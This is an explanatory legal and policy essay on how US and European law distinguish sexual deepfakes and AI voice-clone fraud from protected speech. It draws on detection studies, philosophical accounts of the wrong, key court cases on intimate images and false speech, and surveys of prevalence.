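# How the law separates sexual deepfakes and AI voice fraud from ordinary speech

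## Deepfakes, voice clones and how the law classifies speech

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, traces the word to a Reddit user who in 2017 put celebrities' faces on the performers in pornographic films. Two kinds of deepfake raise the most serious questions about harm to individuals. A synthetic intimate image is a fabricated or altered image showing an identifiable real person nude or in a sexual act. A voice clone is artificial speech that imitates a particular person's voice.

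Sexual deepfakes and voice clones resemble older forms of expression that are usually lawful. An artist may draw a celebrity nude, a novelist may write a sexual scene about one, and a comedian may imitate a president on the radio. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights sided with an artists' association that had exhibited a painting of public figures in sexual positions, which combined painted bodies with heads from newspaper photographs. Such works put a real person into an invented scene, and their makers don't need that person's permission. Many legislatures nevertheless treat the AI versions as harms in their own right.

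It is unclear what justifies treating sexual deepfakes and AI voice fraud differently from ordinary speech. The reason could be their realism, their deceptiveness, how easy they are to make, or some wrong done to the person depicted. The choice affects what the law covers. A law based on deception will not cover a fake nude that is labeled as fake, while a law based only on the use of AI will also cover political cartoons made with it.

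### What the tools produce

Face replacement puts one person's face on another person's body in an existing picture or film. The body and the scene may be real, but the combination is false. Image generation creates the whole picture. Given photographs of a person, current tools can create realistic images or video of them in a range of scenes, including sexual ones. A nudification tool is software or a service that turns an ordinary picture of a person into a synthetic intimate image. Voice cloning uses a short recording of a speaker to produce speech in their voice that they never said.

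Skilled retouchers and effects studios could do some of this long before 2017. Now many of the tools are free or cheap, require no technical expertise and allow anonymous use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that the man who made the audio for a well-known 2024 robocall in President Biden's voice received $150 and used a service that costs as little as $5 a month.

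AI voice clones are good enough to fool many listeners. Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people and played pairs of short clips to 304 participants, who judged whether both clips came from the same person. When a real voice was paired with its clone, participants judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical participant judged them to be the same person in only 11% of trials. A separate group of 300 heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They identified the clones as artificial about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

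*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reported a lower rate in a larger test, with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners judged the clone to be the same speaker in 59% of responses, only ten percentage points below the 69% for another genuine recording of that speaker. The two studies used different speakers, recordings and cloning systems, so the lower rate doesn't show that clones are getting worse.

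Neither result applies directly to a call from a supposed relative. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* used voices that its participants did not know, and it notes that clones may be less convincing to listeners who know the speaker well. A grandparent might therefore recognize a fake more easily than the study's participants did, though panic could remove that advantage.

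Evidence on the prevalence of deepfake intimate images is thinner than widely quoted figures suggest. The claim that 96% of online deepfake videos are pornographic comes from a 2019 count. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated non-consensual intimate images of them. Even this small share would amount to a great many people if it held across whole populations. The survey also misses victims who don't know the images exist.

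### Deceiving an audience, wronging a person

In a fraud call, the harm depends on the victim believing something false. The caller uses a family member's cloned voice to fake a crisis, and the victim sends money at once. The FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its report on 2025, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). These distress calls cost victims a little over $5 million, well under 1% of that total, according to SecureWorld's *FBI*. Both figures are probably too low, since embarrassed victims often do not report and some never learn that the voice was artificial.

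In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) surveyed a representative sample of US adults, who regarded pornographic deepfakes as extremely harmful. Labelling a deepfake as fake reduced the harm respondents saw in it only when it was non-sexual, which suggests that their objection to sexual deepfakes did not depend on deception. Kugler and Pace conclude that sexual deepfakes belong with the law on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which covers intimate images made or shared without the depicted person's consent, and that other deepfakes belong with defamation. Public condemnation alone cannot explain the legal wrong, however, because people also condemn a good deal of speech that the law protects.

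Kirkpatrick, a philosopher at Oxford, offers an explanation that does not depend on harm. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Carl Öhman, in which a man makes a pornographic deepfake of a woman from pictures she has posted herself, with a guarantee that neither she nor anyone else will ever learn of it. The deepfake does not damage her reputation, career or peace of mind, so if he has still wronged her, the wrong must be something else. Kirkpatrick argues that the man violates her authority over the use of her face and voice to create new performances.

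He compares a deepfake to a forged cheque. Suppose you owe someone £50, and they steal your chequebook and forge a cheque for exactly £50. The sum is correct, but they have still wronged you by taking a decision that was yours. Admitting the forgery would not remove the wrong, and he argues that labelling a deepfake does not either, for the same reason.

This account has to leave room for art and imagination, so Kirkpatrick separates depiction from simulation. A painter or caricaturist interprets the subject through their own skill, and a sexual fantasy stays in the mind. A deepfake, however, processes the subject's own biometric data into a lasting object that presents her as the one acting. The distinction is useful but has some odd results. It permits a photorealistic oil painting copied from a photograph, but makes an AI picture of the same scene a wrong even if it looks much less real.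 Legislators often use a realism requirement instead, under which the fake must look or sound authentic.

Not everyone accepts the premise. Öhman himself explains the wrong by pornography's role in the oppression of women. Kirkpatrick replies that a rich and powerful man would be wronged too. The philosophers Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins doubt that making such a deepfake and keeping it for private use is inherently wrong, and Kirkpatrick concedes that intuitions about the private case have reached a stalemate. The case for punishing someone who shares a sexual deepfake is therefore much stronger than the case for punishing someone who only makes one, because sharing adds humiliation, reputational damage and loss of control to any wrong involved in making it.

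### How courts test a law on speech

In the United States, the First Amendment bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* lists a few questions that courts tend to ask in free speech cases: whether the government is regulating speech or conduct, whether the Constitution protects the speech, and whether the regulation depends on the speech's content.

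A content-based law applies to speech because of what it says or shows. A ban on fake nudes looks like one, because applying it requires looking at what the picture shows. Such laws are presumptively unconstitutional (Congressional Research Service, August 2026) and usually face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The government rarely succeeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech* (2023). Courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass, to most restrictions on advertising and to content-neutral laws. It requires a substantial interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest.

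Some speech falls largely outside this protection. The Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* (2024) lists the unprotected categories as obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement, fighting words, true threats, speech integral to criminal conduct, and child sexual abuse material. Speech is not unprotected merely because it is false. To find fraud, a court may require that the speaker knowingly misrepresented a material fact and intended to mislead, and that the listener relied on the misrepresentation or was injured by it. A caller who imitates a grandson to obtain money meets all these conditions, whether or not the caller uses AI.

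A fake nude of an adult fits less well into the existing categories of unprotected speech. Obscenity covers only sexual material that is patently offensive, appeals to prurient interest and lacks serious value, and a plain nude may not qualify. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, and an image labeled as fake may not make one. The Supreme Court has also been unwilling to add new categories, and refused to add violent entertainment or depictions of animal cruelty. A legislature that wants to ban synthetic intimate images must therefore argue that they belong to an existing category or defend the ban under strict scrutiny. Strict scrutiny is hard to satisfy, but several state supreme courts have upheld bans on sharing real intimate images, most of them under that test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

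Legislators can also regulate what a technology does rather than the message it conveys. In 2022 a federal appeals court treated a ban on code that defeats copy protection as content-neutral because it targeted what the code does. The same reasoning might help defend a law on tools or automated calling, but its reach is uncertain because the boundaries between the First Amendment tests keep moving. The commentary *Supreme Court Traps Itself in Muddy First Amendment Standards* criticises the justices for applying intermediate scrutiny to a Texas age-check law that singles out websites by their sexual content.

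European courts start instead from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression and, in its second paragraph, lets states limit it. A limit must have a basis in law, pursue one of the listed aims, such as protecting "the reputation or rights of others", and be necessary in a democratic society. To decide whether a limit is necessary, judges apply a proportionality test in which they look for a pressing social need, weigh the nature and severity of the penalty, and check whether the state has given relevant and sufficient reasons, as Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2023) summarises the case law.

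Article 10 covers a broad range of expression. The European Court of Human Rights' guide to the article includes photomontages, statements in private letters and calls to abstain from voting, although an insult with no other purpose may fall outside its protection. The outcome then depends mostly on how the court balances the expression against competing interests, and it gives more weight to satire of a politician than to gossip for entertainment.

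The European Union has a parallel guarantee of free expression in Article 11 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the EU's institutions, and its member states when they implement EU law. Under Article 52, any limit on this right must be provided for by law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate. Because a European court can weigh the depicted person's rights directly, without first deciding which category the speech falls into, a ban on synthetic intimate images is easier to uphold there than in the United States.

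### Reading a statute in five parts

Laws with almost the same title can cover very different behaviour. A law's scope usually depends on five parts of its text: the subject matter, the prohibited act, the required state of mind, consent and the exceptions.

A law's definition of the material it covers determines whether an image must show nudity, look real or involve AI. These definitions are often poorly drafted. FIRE, a US free-speech group, objects that some election bills define "deepfake" so broadly that they cover material made without AI or showing no identifiable person.

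Laws on sexual deepfakes may forbid making the image, asking someone else to make it, possessing it, sharing it or threatening to share it. In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, Bailie (2026) compared these offences across several countries for the Northern Ireland Assembly and found that a range of jurisdictions punish sharing the images, while a smaller but growing number also punish making them and asking others to make them.

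The mental element is what the accused must have known or intended. Some offences require proof of a motive, such as causing distress. Others, which Bailie calls consent-based, require proof only that the accused acted deliberately and without consent, so prosecutors need not establish whether the motive was cruelty, gratification or a joke. Consent covers only the specific act agreed to, so a woman who agrees to be photographed has not thereby agreed to have the photograph altered, nor does agreeing to the making of an image mean agreeing to its publication. Exceptions exclude cases such as reports to the police, medical use or matters of public concern.

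The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it an offence to knowingly publish online an intimate "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without that person's consent, if the publisher intends harm or causes it. Prosecutors must also prove that the image is not a matter of public concern. In England and Wales, it is an offence to intentionally create an intimate image without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. Someone who makes a fake and shows it to nobody may therefore have committed the English offence, but not the American one, which requires publication.

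### Six example cases

Six cases bring out these differences:

1. A man makes a realistic fake nude of a colleague and keeps it private.
2. He posts the same image with the label "AI-generated".
3. He makes a realistic fake of the colleague in a bikini.
4. An artist publishes a cartoon nude of a head of government.
5. A fraudster dials a number by hand and, in the cloned voice of the victim's grandson, asks for bail money.
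6. An automated call in a candidate's cloned voice tells people not to vote.

A nude deepfake that a man makes of a colleague and keeps private tests whether a law forbids creating such an image or only sharing it. The moral argument is also most contested in this case. If he posts the image with a label saying it is fake, the colleague's humiliation is plain, but a law that requires deception is hard to apply. Whether a law that requires realism covers the post depends on its wording, because the picture can look authentic while the caption says it is fake. Labels also help viewers less than the people who add them hope. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report* cites, warning labels raised the accuracy with which people identified AI-generated videos only from 10.7% to 21.6%.

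The bikini picture falls outside any definition that requires nudity or a sexual act. On Kirkpatrick's account, it wrongs the colleague in the same way as the nude, because the man used her face without permission in both. But a ban on every realistic picture that its subject dislikes would be very hard to defend under strict scrutiny or proportionality, so legislators have to limit which pictures they ban.

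The cartoon's lack of realism and its political subject both favour the artist. In the Austrian case, the European judges stressed that the bodies were unrealistic and exaggerated, that black bars hid the eyes, and that a politician must tolerate more criticism than a private person. An artist who made a photorealistic nude of the same head of government could rely only on the political argument, because the image would not be an obvious exaggeration.

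The bail call is fraud under ordinary law, but it is an open question whether using a voice clone should add anything, such as a heavier sentence or a legal claim for the grandson whose voice the caller cloned. US law lets a legislature single out part of an unprotected category of speech if it does so for the same reason the whole category is unprotected. A heavier penalty for fraud by voice clone would probably meet that test, since the reason for it is that clones make deception easier. Telephone law may also treat a single personal call dialled by hand differently from an automated campaign.

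The voting call is modeled on the Biden robocall, which reached an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024. Nobody loses money to such a call, so fraud law fits it poorly. A real candidate could lawfully deliver the same message, and the European Court gives appeals to abstain from voting heightened protection as political expression. The lie is about who is speaking, and a legislature can punish that impersonation or the intent to keep voters at home. It can also restrict automated calls in artificial voices regardless of their message, including a call urging everyone to vote.

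## Older law on intimate images, altered images and lies

By 2017, when the first sexual deepfakes appeared, 39 US states had made it a crime to share real intimate images of someone without their consent. New Jersey passed the first of these laws in 2004, and most of the others came after 2013, according to Justice Neville (2019) in *The People of the State of Illinois v. Bethany Austin*. Legislators could also look to federal decisions about altered pictures of children and to a Supreme Court ruling on when the government may punish a lie. Nobody had developed these laws and rulings with fake nudes of adults in mind, and they apply unevenly to such images.

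### Laws against sharing real intimate images

Bethany Austin found nude photographs that a neighbour had sent to her fiancé, whose account also delivered his text messages to her tablet. After the couple separated, he told relatives and friends that Austin was crazy and had stopped cooking and doing chores. She responded with a letter giving her version of events and enclosed four of the pictures. Illinois charged her under a law against intentionally sharing a nude or sexual image of an identifiable adult. Prosecutors had to show that a reasonable person would have known the pictures were to remain private, and that Austin knew or should have known that the neighbour did not consent. They did not have to show that she meant any harm, although most other states required a motive of that kind.

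A trial judge dismissed the charge on First Amendment grounds, but the Illinois Supreme Court reinstated it 5–2 in 2019. Both sides had assumed that strict scrutiny applied, but Neville applied intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that the crime depends on how someone obtained and published an image, not on what it shows, because sharing the same picture with consent is lawful. He added that the pictures concerned a purely private matter, on which speech has weaker protection, and compared the law to bans on disclosing medical records and Social Security numbers.

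Justice Garman, dissenting, replied that the law was content-based, because Austin would have committed no crime if she had enclosed an unflattering photograph of the neighbour fully clothed, obtained in the same way. The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, also attacked the use of intermediate scrutiny, in a brief to the US Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case. When Indiana's lawyers later borrowed the Illinois reasoning, the Indiana Supreme Court (2022) rejected it. The judges held that a court must first ask whether a law singles out a subject on its face, and that a law limited to nudity and sexual activity plainly does. They still upheld Indiana's law under strict scrutiny, as judges in Vermont and Minnesota had done with their states' laws.

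The Vermont case began when Rebekah VanBuren got into a man's Facebook account without permission and found nude photographs that another woman had sent him. She posted them publicly, tagged the woman and told the woman she was going to ruin her, according to the opinion in Justia's *Vermont v. VanBuren*. The majority found a compelling interest in preventing such disclosures because the harm is severe and speech on purely private matters has low constitutional value. It considered the law narrow for defining the images precisely, requiring an intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten, coerce or profit, and excluding matters of public concern. Justice Skoglund disagreed. She thought civil suits offered a less restrictive remedy, and she doubted that the state could override free speech to protect people "from their own folly". The majority answered that the risk of heavy damages can deter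 speech more than prosecution does.

In Minnesota, Michael Casillas used his former girlfriend's passwords to take a sexual video from her cloud storage, then sent it to 44 people and posted it online. In *State v. Casillas*, Justice Hudson (2020) left open whether the state's law against sharing such images without consent was content-based, because she found that it would survive strict scrutiny either way. Media Coalition's *Minnesota v. Casillas* reports that publishers and press photographers had objected to the law because it did not require intent to harm and allowed convictions for mere negligence about consent. Hudson considered it enough that the law required the sharing to be intentional and had seven exemptions, including ones for medical treatment, research and matters of public interest.

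Texas came closest to losing its law on intimate images. A lower court struck it down because it could convict someone who had no reason to know the circumstances in which a picture was made, as the Texas State Prosecuting Attorney explains. The state's highest criminal court upheld the law in 2021 by interpreting it not to cover people who share such images unknowingly, Canizales (2021) reported. The Indiana court counted 48 states with such laws by 2021, none of which had ultimately been struck down.

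Legal scholars also disagree about the test. *When Free Speech and Privacy Collide* recommends the Illinois approach, while *Revenge Porn and the First Amendment* would deny such images First Amendment protection altogether. The choice of test has made little practical difference for real images. The Vermont judges noted in a footnote that strict scrutiny of purely private speech might look much like intermediate scrutiny.

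### The missing private fact

The judges' reasons matter more for deepfakes than the test they applied. Neville traced the Illinois law to an older civil claim, the public disclosure of private facts. That claim lets people sue anyone who publicises something from their private life, if the disclosure is highly offensive and of no legitimate public concern. A synthetic intimate image discloses no such fact about the person whose face it shows, because the body is someone else's or is computer-generated. The comparison with medical records fails for the same reason, since a rule against leaking a patient's file does not cover someone who invents a diagnosis.

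The Vermont court upheld the statute but affirmed the dismissal of the charge against VanBuren, because prosecutors could not prove that the woman who had sent the photographs had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The court made that expectation an element of the crime because it considered the state's interest minimal without it. The woman had sent the photographs to a man with whom she was not in a relationship, and prosecutors had no evidence that he had promised to keep them to himself.

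If VanBuren had instead taken a portrait from the woman's public profile and used a nudification tool on it, the prosecution would have been even weaker on the court's reasoning. The portrait was already public, and the woman could have had no expectation of privacy in a nude photograph that did not exist.

The definition of an image was less of an obstacle, at least in Illinois, where it included any "depiction or portrayal" of a human body. The trial judge in Austin's case had worried that the law would make criminals of grandchildren who found and shared their grandfather's nude sketches of their late grandmother. The state's Supreme Court replied that the dead cannot suffer the injury the law addresses and that people who pose for a professional artist expect others to see the result. It did not say that the law excludes sketches, so a fabricated picture might also have counted as an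 image. Prosecutors would still have needed to show that the accused obtained it in circumstances that called for privacy.

The Illinois and Vermont courts both relied on *The Right to Privacy*, the 1890 article in which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a new legal claim. They objected to the exposure of secrets and to the circulation of portraits without consent, and they thought it even worse to reproduce a woman's face and form through "graphic descriptions colored to suit a gross and depraved imagination". That last complaint is about invented depictions and would cover a deepfake quite well. American privacy law might have developed differently, but the state laws on intimate images grew out of the part that deals with true disclosures.

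The judges' reasoning about harm applies to deepfakes much better. They described employers who search for an applicant's name and find nude pictures, strangers who harass and threaten the person shown, and severe emotional distress. A convincing fake can cause all of this, and even a labelled one can humiliate. A legislature could therefore use the same evidence of harm to defend a deepfake ban under strict scrutiny, but it could no longer argue that it was only protecting confidences.

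### Altered pictures of real children

Congress tried to deal with realistic fakes as early as 1996. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of that year extended the federal ban on sexual images of real minors to any sexual image that "appears to be" of a minor, even if no child was involved in making it. It also covered innocent pictures of real children altered to look sexual, and material promoted in a way that gave the impression of showing minors in sexual conduct. An adult-film trade association, a publisher, a painter and a photographer challenged the rules on apparent minors and on promotion. The Supreme Court struck both down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

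Justice Kennedy's majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, contrasts virtual images with those in *New York v. Ferber* (1982). In that case, the court allowed states to ban sexual images of children without proving them obscene, because such an image records a crime, its circulation injures the child again, and the money it earns encourages further abuse. A wholly virtual image, Kennedy wrote, "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The government argued that virtual images might encourage abusers or help them seduce children. Kennedy considered these links too indirect, because the harm would depend on a later unlawful act. The ban also ignored artistic merit, and he worried that it could suppress films on the themes of *Romeo and Juliet*.

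Kennedy wrote that altered pictures of real children "implicate the interests of real children" and so come closer to the images in *Ferber*. But the court did not rule on the part of the law covering these pictures, which none of the challengers had contested, as the ACLU's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech* pointed out at the time.

Federal appeals courts then upheld the ban on these "morphed" images but disagreed about why. In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), the defendant had put the faces of real girls on the bodies of adult women and argued that no child had taken part in any sexual act. The Second Circuit held that the images had no First Amendment protection because they harm the reputation and emotional well-being of a recognisable child even when the body is not hers.

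The Sixth Circuit took a similar view in *Doe v. Boland* (2012), a civil case. Dean Boland, a lawyer and expert witness, had altered stock photographs of two girls to make courtroom exhibits showing how hard it is to tell real images from fake ones. The girls won $300,000 from him despite that purpose.

The Eighth Circuit reasoned differently in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), about a man who had combined his half-sister's face with an adult's body and sent her the result. The court held that the picture was not in the unprotected category because nobody had abused a child to make it. It still upheld the conviction under strict scrutiny, finding a compelling interest in protecting children from this kind of injury and no less restrictive way to do it. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), the Fifth Circuit sided with the Second and Sixth Circuits. New Hampshire's highest court had gone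 further than the Eighth Circuit in protecting such pictures in 2008, when it overturned the conviction of a man who had only possessed them.

The disagreement did not change the outcome for the defendants in the federal cases, but it matters to adult victims. A ruling that morphed images belong to the category of child pornography does not help an adult. The Eighth Circuit's approach is more useful because it upholds a ban on protected speech based on the injury to the person whose face appears. The analogy has limits, since courts accept the protection of children as a compelling interest far more readily than the protection of adults. Still, these judges found that images of a scene that never took place had seriously injured a real person, an issue the laws on private images had not raised.

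### Why a lie is not enough

*United States v. Stevens* (2010) makes it very difficult for a court to declare fake nudes an unprotected category of speech. Robert Stevens had sold videos of dogfights, and the government prosecuted him under a federal law against commercial depictions of animal cruelty. The government asked the Supreme Court to deny protection to any class of speech whose social costs outweigh its value. By eight votes to one, the justices called this idea "startling and dangerous" and struck down the law as too broad. They explained *Ferber* as a case about speech closely tied to a crime, not one decided by weighing costs against benefits. The court left room for unprotected categories that it had never named, but only where there is a long tradition of prohibiting the speech.

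State judges heeded the warning. The Vermont court called non-consensual pornography "a strong candidate" for a new category of unprotected speech, because privacy claims had existed for more than a century, but it left that decision to the US Supreme Court. Courts in Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana also declined to create one. Hudson added that the categories depend on the content of speech and not on how someone transmits it. The case for a category covering synthetic images is weaker still. A legislature could cite the long history of laws against libel and forgery, but laws against sexual composites of adults have no comparable history.

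Being false does not remove a deepfake's free-speech protection either. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a newly elected member of a California water board, told a public meeting that he held the Congressional Medal of Honor. He had never served in the military. A federal law, the Stolen Valor Act, made the claim a crime even if he gained nothing by it and no one believed him. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), six of the nine justices voted to strike the law down, though they did not all join one opinion.

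Kennedy, writing for four justices, accepted that earlier decisions had described false statements as worthless, but said those decisions concerned defamation, fraud or some other recognised harm, never falsehood alone. He reasoned that if the state could punish a lie without such a harm, it could list subjects on which lying was a crime, and he saw no clear limit to that power. He also pointed to a milder remedy, a public database of medal winners that would expose impostors.

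Under the same opinion, the state may still punish people who lie to obtain money or another valuable benefit, commit perjury, or pose as government officials, since such impersonation undermines public trust in official acts. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, applied a more flexible test and reached a similar result. He noted that valid laws against lying usually require proof of a specific harm to identifiable victims, and that impersonation laws may require that the deceit led someone to act. Following this guidance, Congress rewrote the Stolen Valor Act in 2013 to cover only people who lie about medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

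Under *Alvarez*, the bail call can still be punished as fraud. The TCPA separately restricts calls in artificial voices, whether or not the caller lies. The law is less settled on impersonating a private person without seeking gain, because Kennedy's examples concerned officials and false claims to speak for the government. The maker of a fake nude posted to humiliate a colleague may gain nothing, so a law against such images has to rest on the injury to the person depicted. *Alvarez* is also the main obstacle for laws on election deepfakes, where the victim of the lie is often the public.

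### Obscenity, defamation, publicity and distress

Victims of sexual deepfakes could already use several older areas of law. Each would sometimes work, but none was designed to protect a person from an invented sexual image.

The Vermont judges explained that obscenity law is meant to spare unwilling viewers and children, while a law on intimate images protects the person depicted. That person's consent is therefore not part of the legal test for obscenity. Minnesota's lawyers argued that the lack of consent itself makes an image offensive, but the state's courts rejected this as inconsistent with the test. Hudson gave the example of a man who, against his wife's wishes, shares a picture of her breastfeeding. The picture violates her privacy but does not appeal to a prurient interest in sex. An explicit deepfake is more likely to be obscene than such a picture.

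Defamation law fits better when viewers believe the fake is real. A fake picture can falsely imply that a woman posed for pornography. Because its maker knows this is false, even a celebrity could prove the high degree of fault that US law requires in suits by public figures. A private person suing over a private matter has less to prove. But someone who only shares the picture may believe it is real, which makes fault harder to prove, and labeling the picture as fake removes the false statement on which the claim depends.

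Courts did not always require that viewers could believe an image before its subject could sue for libel. In *Burton v. Crowell Publishing* (1936), a federal appeals court let a steeplechase rider sue over a cigarette advertisement whose photograph accidentally made him look grotesque and indecent, although no viewer would have taken the illusion for fact. Modern free speech law leaves little room for such a claim.

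Publicity rights let people control the use of their name or likeness, mostly in commerce. New York's 1903 statute, one of the earliest, covers use for advertising or trade, and many other states protect against similar commercial uses. These rights sound close to what Kirkpatrick thinks a deepfake violates, but they may not cover a man who makes a fake nude of his colleague for amusement, because he isn't using it to sell anything.

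The same limit applies to voices. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court allowed the singer Bette Midler to sue over a car advertisement in which another singer had deliberately imitated her. The ruling shows that even a human mimic can be liable, but the judges confined it to imitations that are used to sell a product and that copy the distinctive, widely known voice of a professional singer. It therefore does not cover the bail call, because the grandson is not a famous singer and his voice is not used to sell a product.

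That leaves a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires neither a false statement nor a commercial use. The Supreme Court limited such claims in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Hustler printed a mock advertisement, labeled a parody in small print, in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell seemed to describe drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably have taken the text as fact, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. The Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure cannot recover for distress caused by a publication without proving that it contained a false statement of fact and that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Without that rule, jurors could punish satire simply because they found it outrageous, and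 political cartoonists have long relied on cruelty and exaggeration.

The magazine's piece had much in common with a labelled sexual deepfake, since it put a real, named man in a degrading sexual scene he had never taken part in. It is the hardest of the older cases for a legislator. One reason not to extend it to every fake nude is that Falwell was a public figure who took part in national debates. Another is that the words on the page did not look like evidence that the scene had happened. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the court later protected hateful picketing near a soldier's funeral, largely because the signs addressed public issues, but it said that speech on purely private matters often receives less protection. A woman who is not a public figure could therefore still sue a male colleague who made a fake nude of her. She would have to show outrageous conduct and severe distress, and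 if he never showed the image to anyone, she might never learn that she had a claim.

Civil claims also have practical weaknesses, which the Illinois court described. Suing is expensive, anonymous posters are hard to identify, and many defendants have no money to pay damages. A victim can sometimes use copyright to make a website remove a picture, but only if she owns the rights, which she generally does if she took the original photograph herself. A 1996 federal law also shields websites from most civil claims over what their users post. These problems, which are just as serious for fakes, helped persuade judges that criminal penalties for sharing real images were justified.

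### The duty to protect in Europe

European law starts from the right to private life, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. The European Court of Human Rights has long read Article 8 to require states both to respect private life themselves and to protect people from serious intrusions by other private individuals, if necessary through criminal law.

*Volodina v. Russia (No. 2)* (2021) applied that duty to online abuse. Valeriya Volodina's former partner had used her name and intimate photographs in fake social media profiles, hidden a tracking device in her bag and sent her death threats. The police took almost two years to open a criminal investigation, and the case ended when the time limit for prosecution ran out. Russian criminal law could already have covered some of his conduct, but the court found a violation of Article 8 because the authorities had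 failed to protect her or to investigate effectively. In *M.Ș.D. v. Romania* (2024), it again found a violation because the authorities had not effectively protected a woman whose former boyfriend had spread her intimate photographs online.

A state can also breach the convention by leaving a gap in its law. In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), a man had hidden a camera in a bathroom to film his fourteen-year-old stepdaughter. Swedish courts acquitted him because no offence then in force covered what he had done, and the European Court held that Sweden had failed to protect her. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), which is closer to a deepfake case, someone had posted a false dating advertisement in the name of a twelve-year-old boy, with a link to his picture, and Finnish confidentiality rules prevented the police from learning who it was. The court found a violation because the advertisement had made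 the boy a target for sexual approaches and the law gave him no effective way to find the person responsible. It did not require that any private fact had been revealed.

None of these judgments concerned a synthetic intimate image. Governments still have considerable freedom to choose how they protect people, and a European ban must satisfy the proportionality test for limits on expression. But a victim can take a state to court for lacking an adequate law against such abuse, or for failing to enforce the law it has.

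In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process does not usually require the state to protect people from private violence. A US legislature that ignores sexual deepfakes therefore breaks no constitutional duty, and victims generally cannot challenge its inaction. The legislature has to justify itself only when it passes a law against them, whereas a European legislature may have to justify its failure to pass one.

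## The first laws against sexual deepfakes, 2017 to 2023

On 2 November 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" opened a forum of the same name, where members used deep-learning software to put the faces of female celebrities into pornographic films. Reddit closed the forum on 7 February 2018, but programmers elsewhere kept improving the software, and new forums and paid services soon replaced the original, according to *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019). Virginia and California passed laws against such material in 2019. New York and Texas followed, and in 2023 the UK Parliament created a new offence of sharing such material in England and Wales. These laws differ on whether the wrong is malice, deception or simply the lack of consent.

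### What the first counts found

Ajder and Patrini's team worked for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold software for detecting deepfakes. By September 2019 they had found 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice the 7,964 they had counted in December 2018. Of the 14,678, 96% were pornographic. The people depicted in the pornographic videos they analysed were all women, 99% worked in entertainment, and a quarter were South Korean pop singers. Videos on the four largest specialist sites had drawn more than 134 million views.

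These figures are out of date, and even in 2019 they didn't measure how common sexual deepfakes of ordinary people were. The company searched public websites in English, so it mostly found fakes of famous women posted for strangers and would have missed a video passed around an office or a school.

That June, developers released an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. They withdrew it within days, after a journalist wrote about it, but other people repackaged the software and kept distributing it. Even the paid version put a small watermark on each picture marking it as fake. Makers of sexual deepfakes were therefore already using labels when the first legislators had to decide whether labeling a fake should make a legal difference.

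### What surveys add

Surveys give a better idea of how many people are affected. In May and June 2023, the polling company YouGov questioned 16,693 adults in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024). Respondents who said someone had digitally altered a sexual image of them since they turned 18 were asked whether it was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake. Across the ten countries, 1.2% said someone had made a deepfake of them, 1.3% that someone had shared one and 1.2% that someone had threatened to share one. In all, 2.2% reported at least one of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2.2% as the share of people who had such images made of them, but the survey's figure for that is 1.2%.

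YouGov's question about deepfakes covered only videos, so it excluded fake photographs, which are easier to make. Men were about twice as likely as women to report that someone had made a deepfake of them or threatened to share one. That is surprising given Deeptrace's all-female sample, but Deeptrace looked at public pornography sites, where celebrities dominated, while YouGov asked ordinary people about their own lives. YouGov's rates are also based on only a few hundred positive answers.

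Most image-based abuse in 2023 still involved real pictures. In the same ten-country survey, 22.6% of respondents said someone had taken, made, shared or threatened to share a sexual image of them without consent (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025, *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*). Men and women reported this at similar rates, but women reported greater harm.

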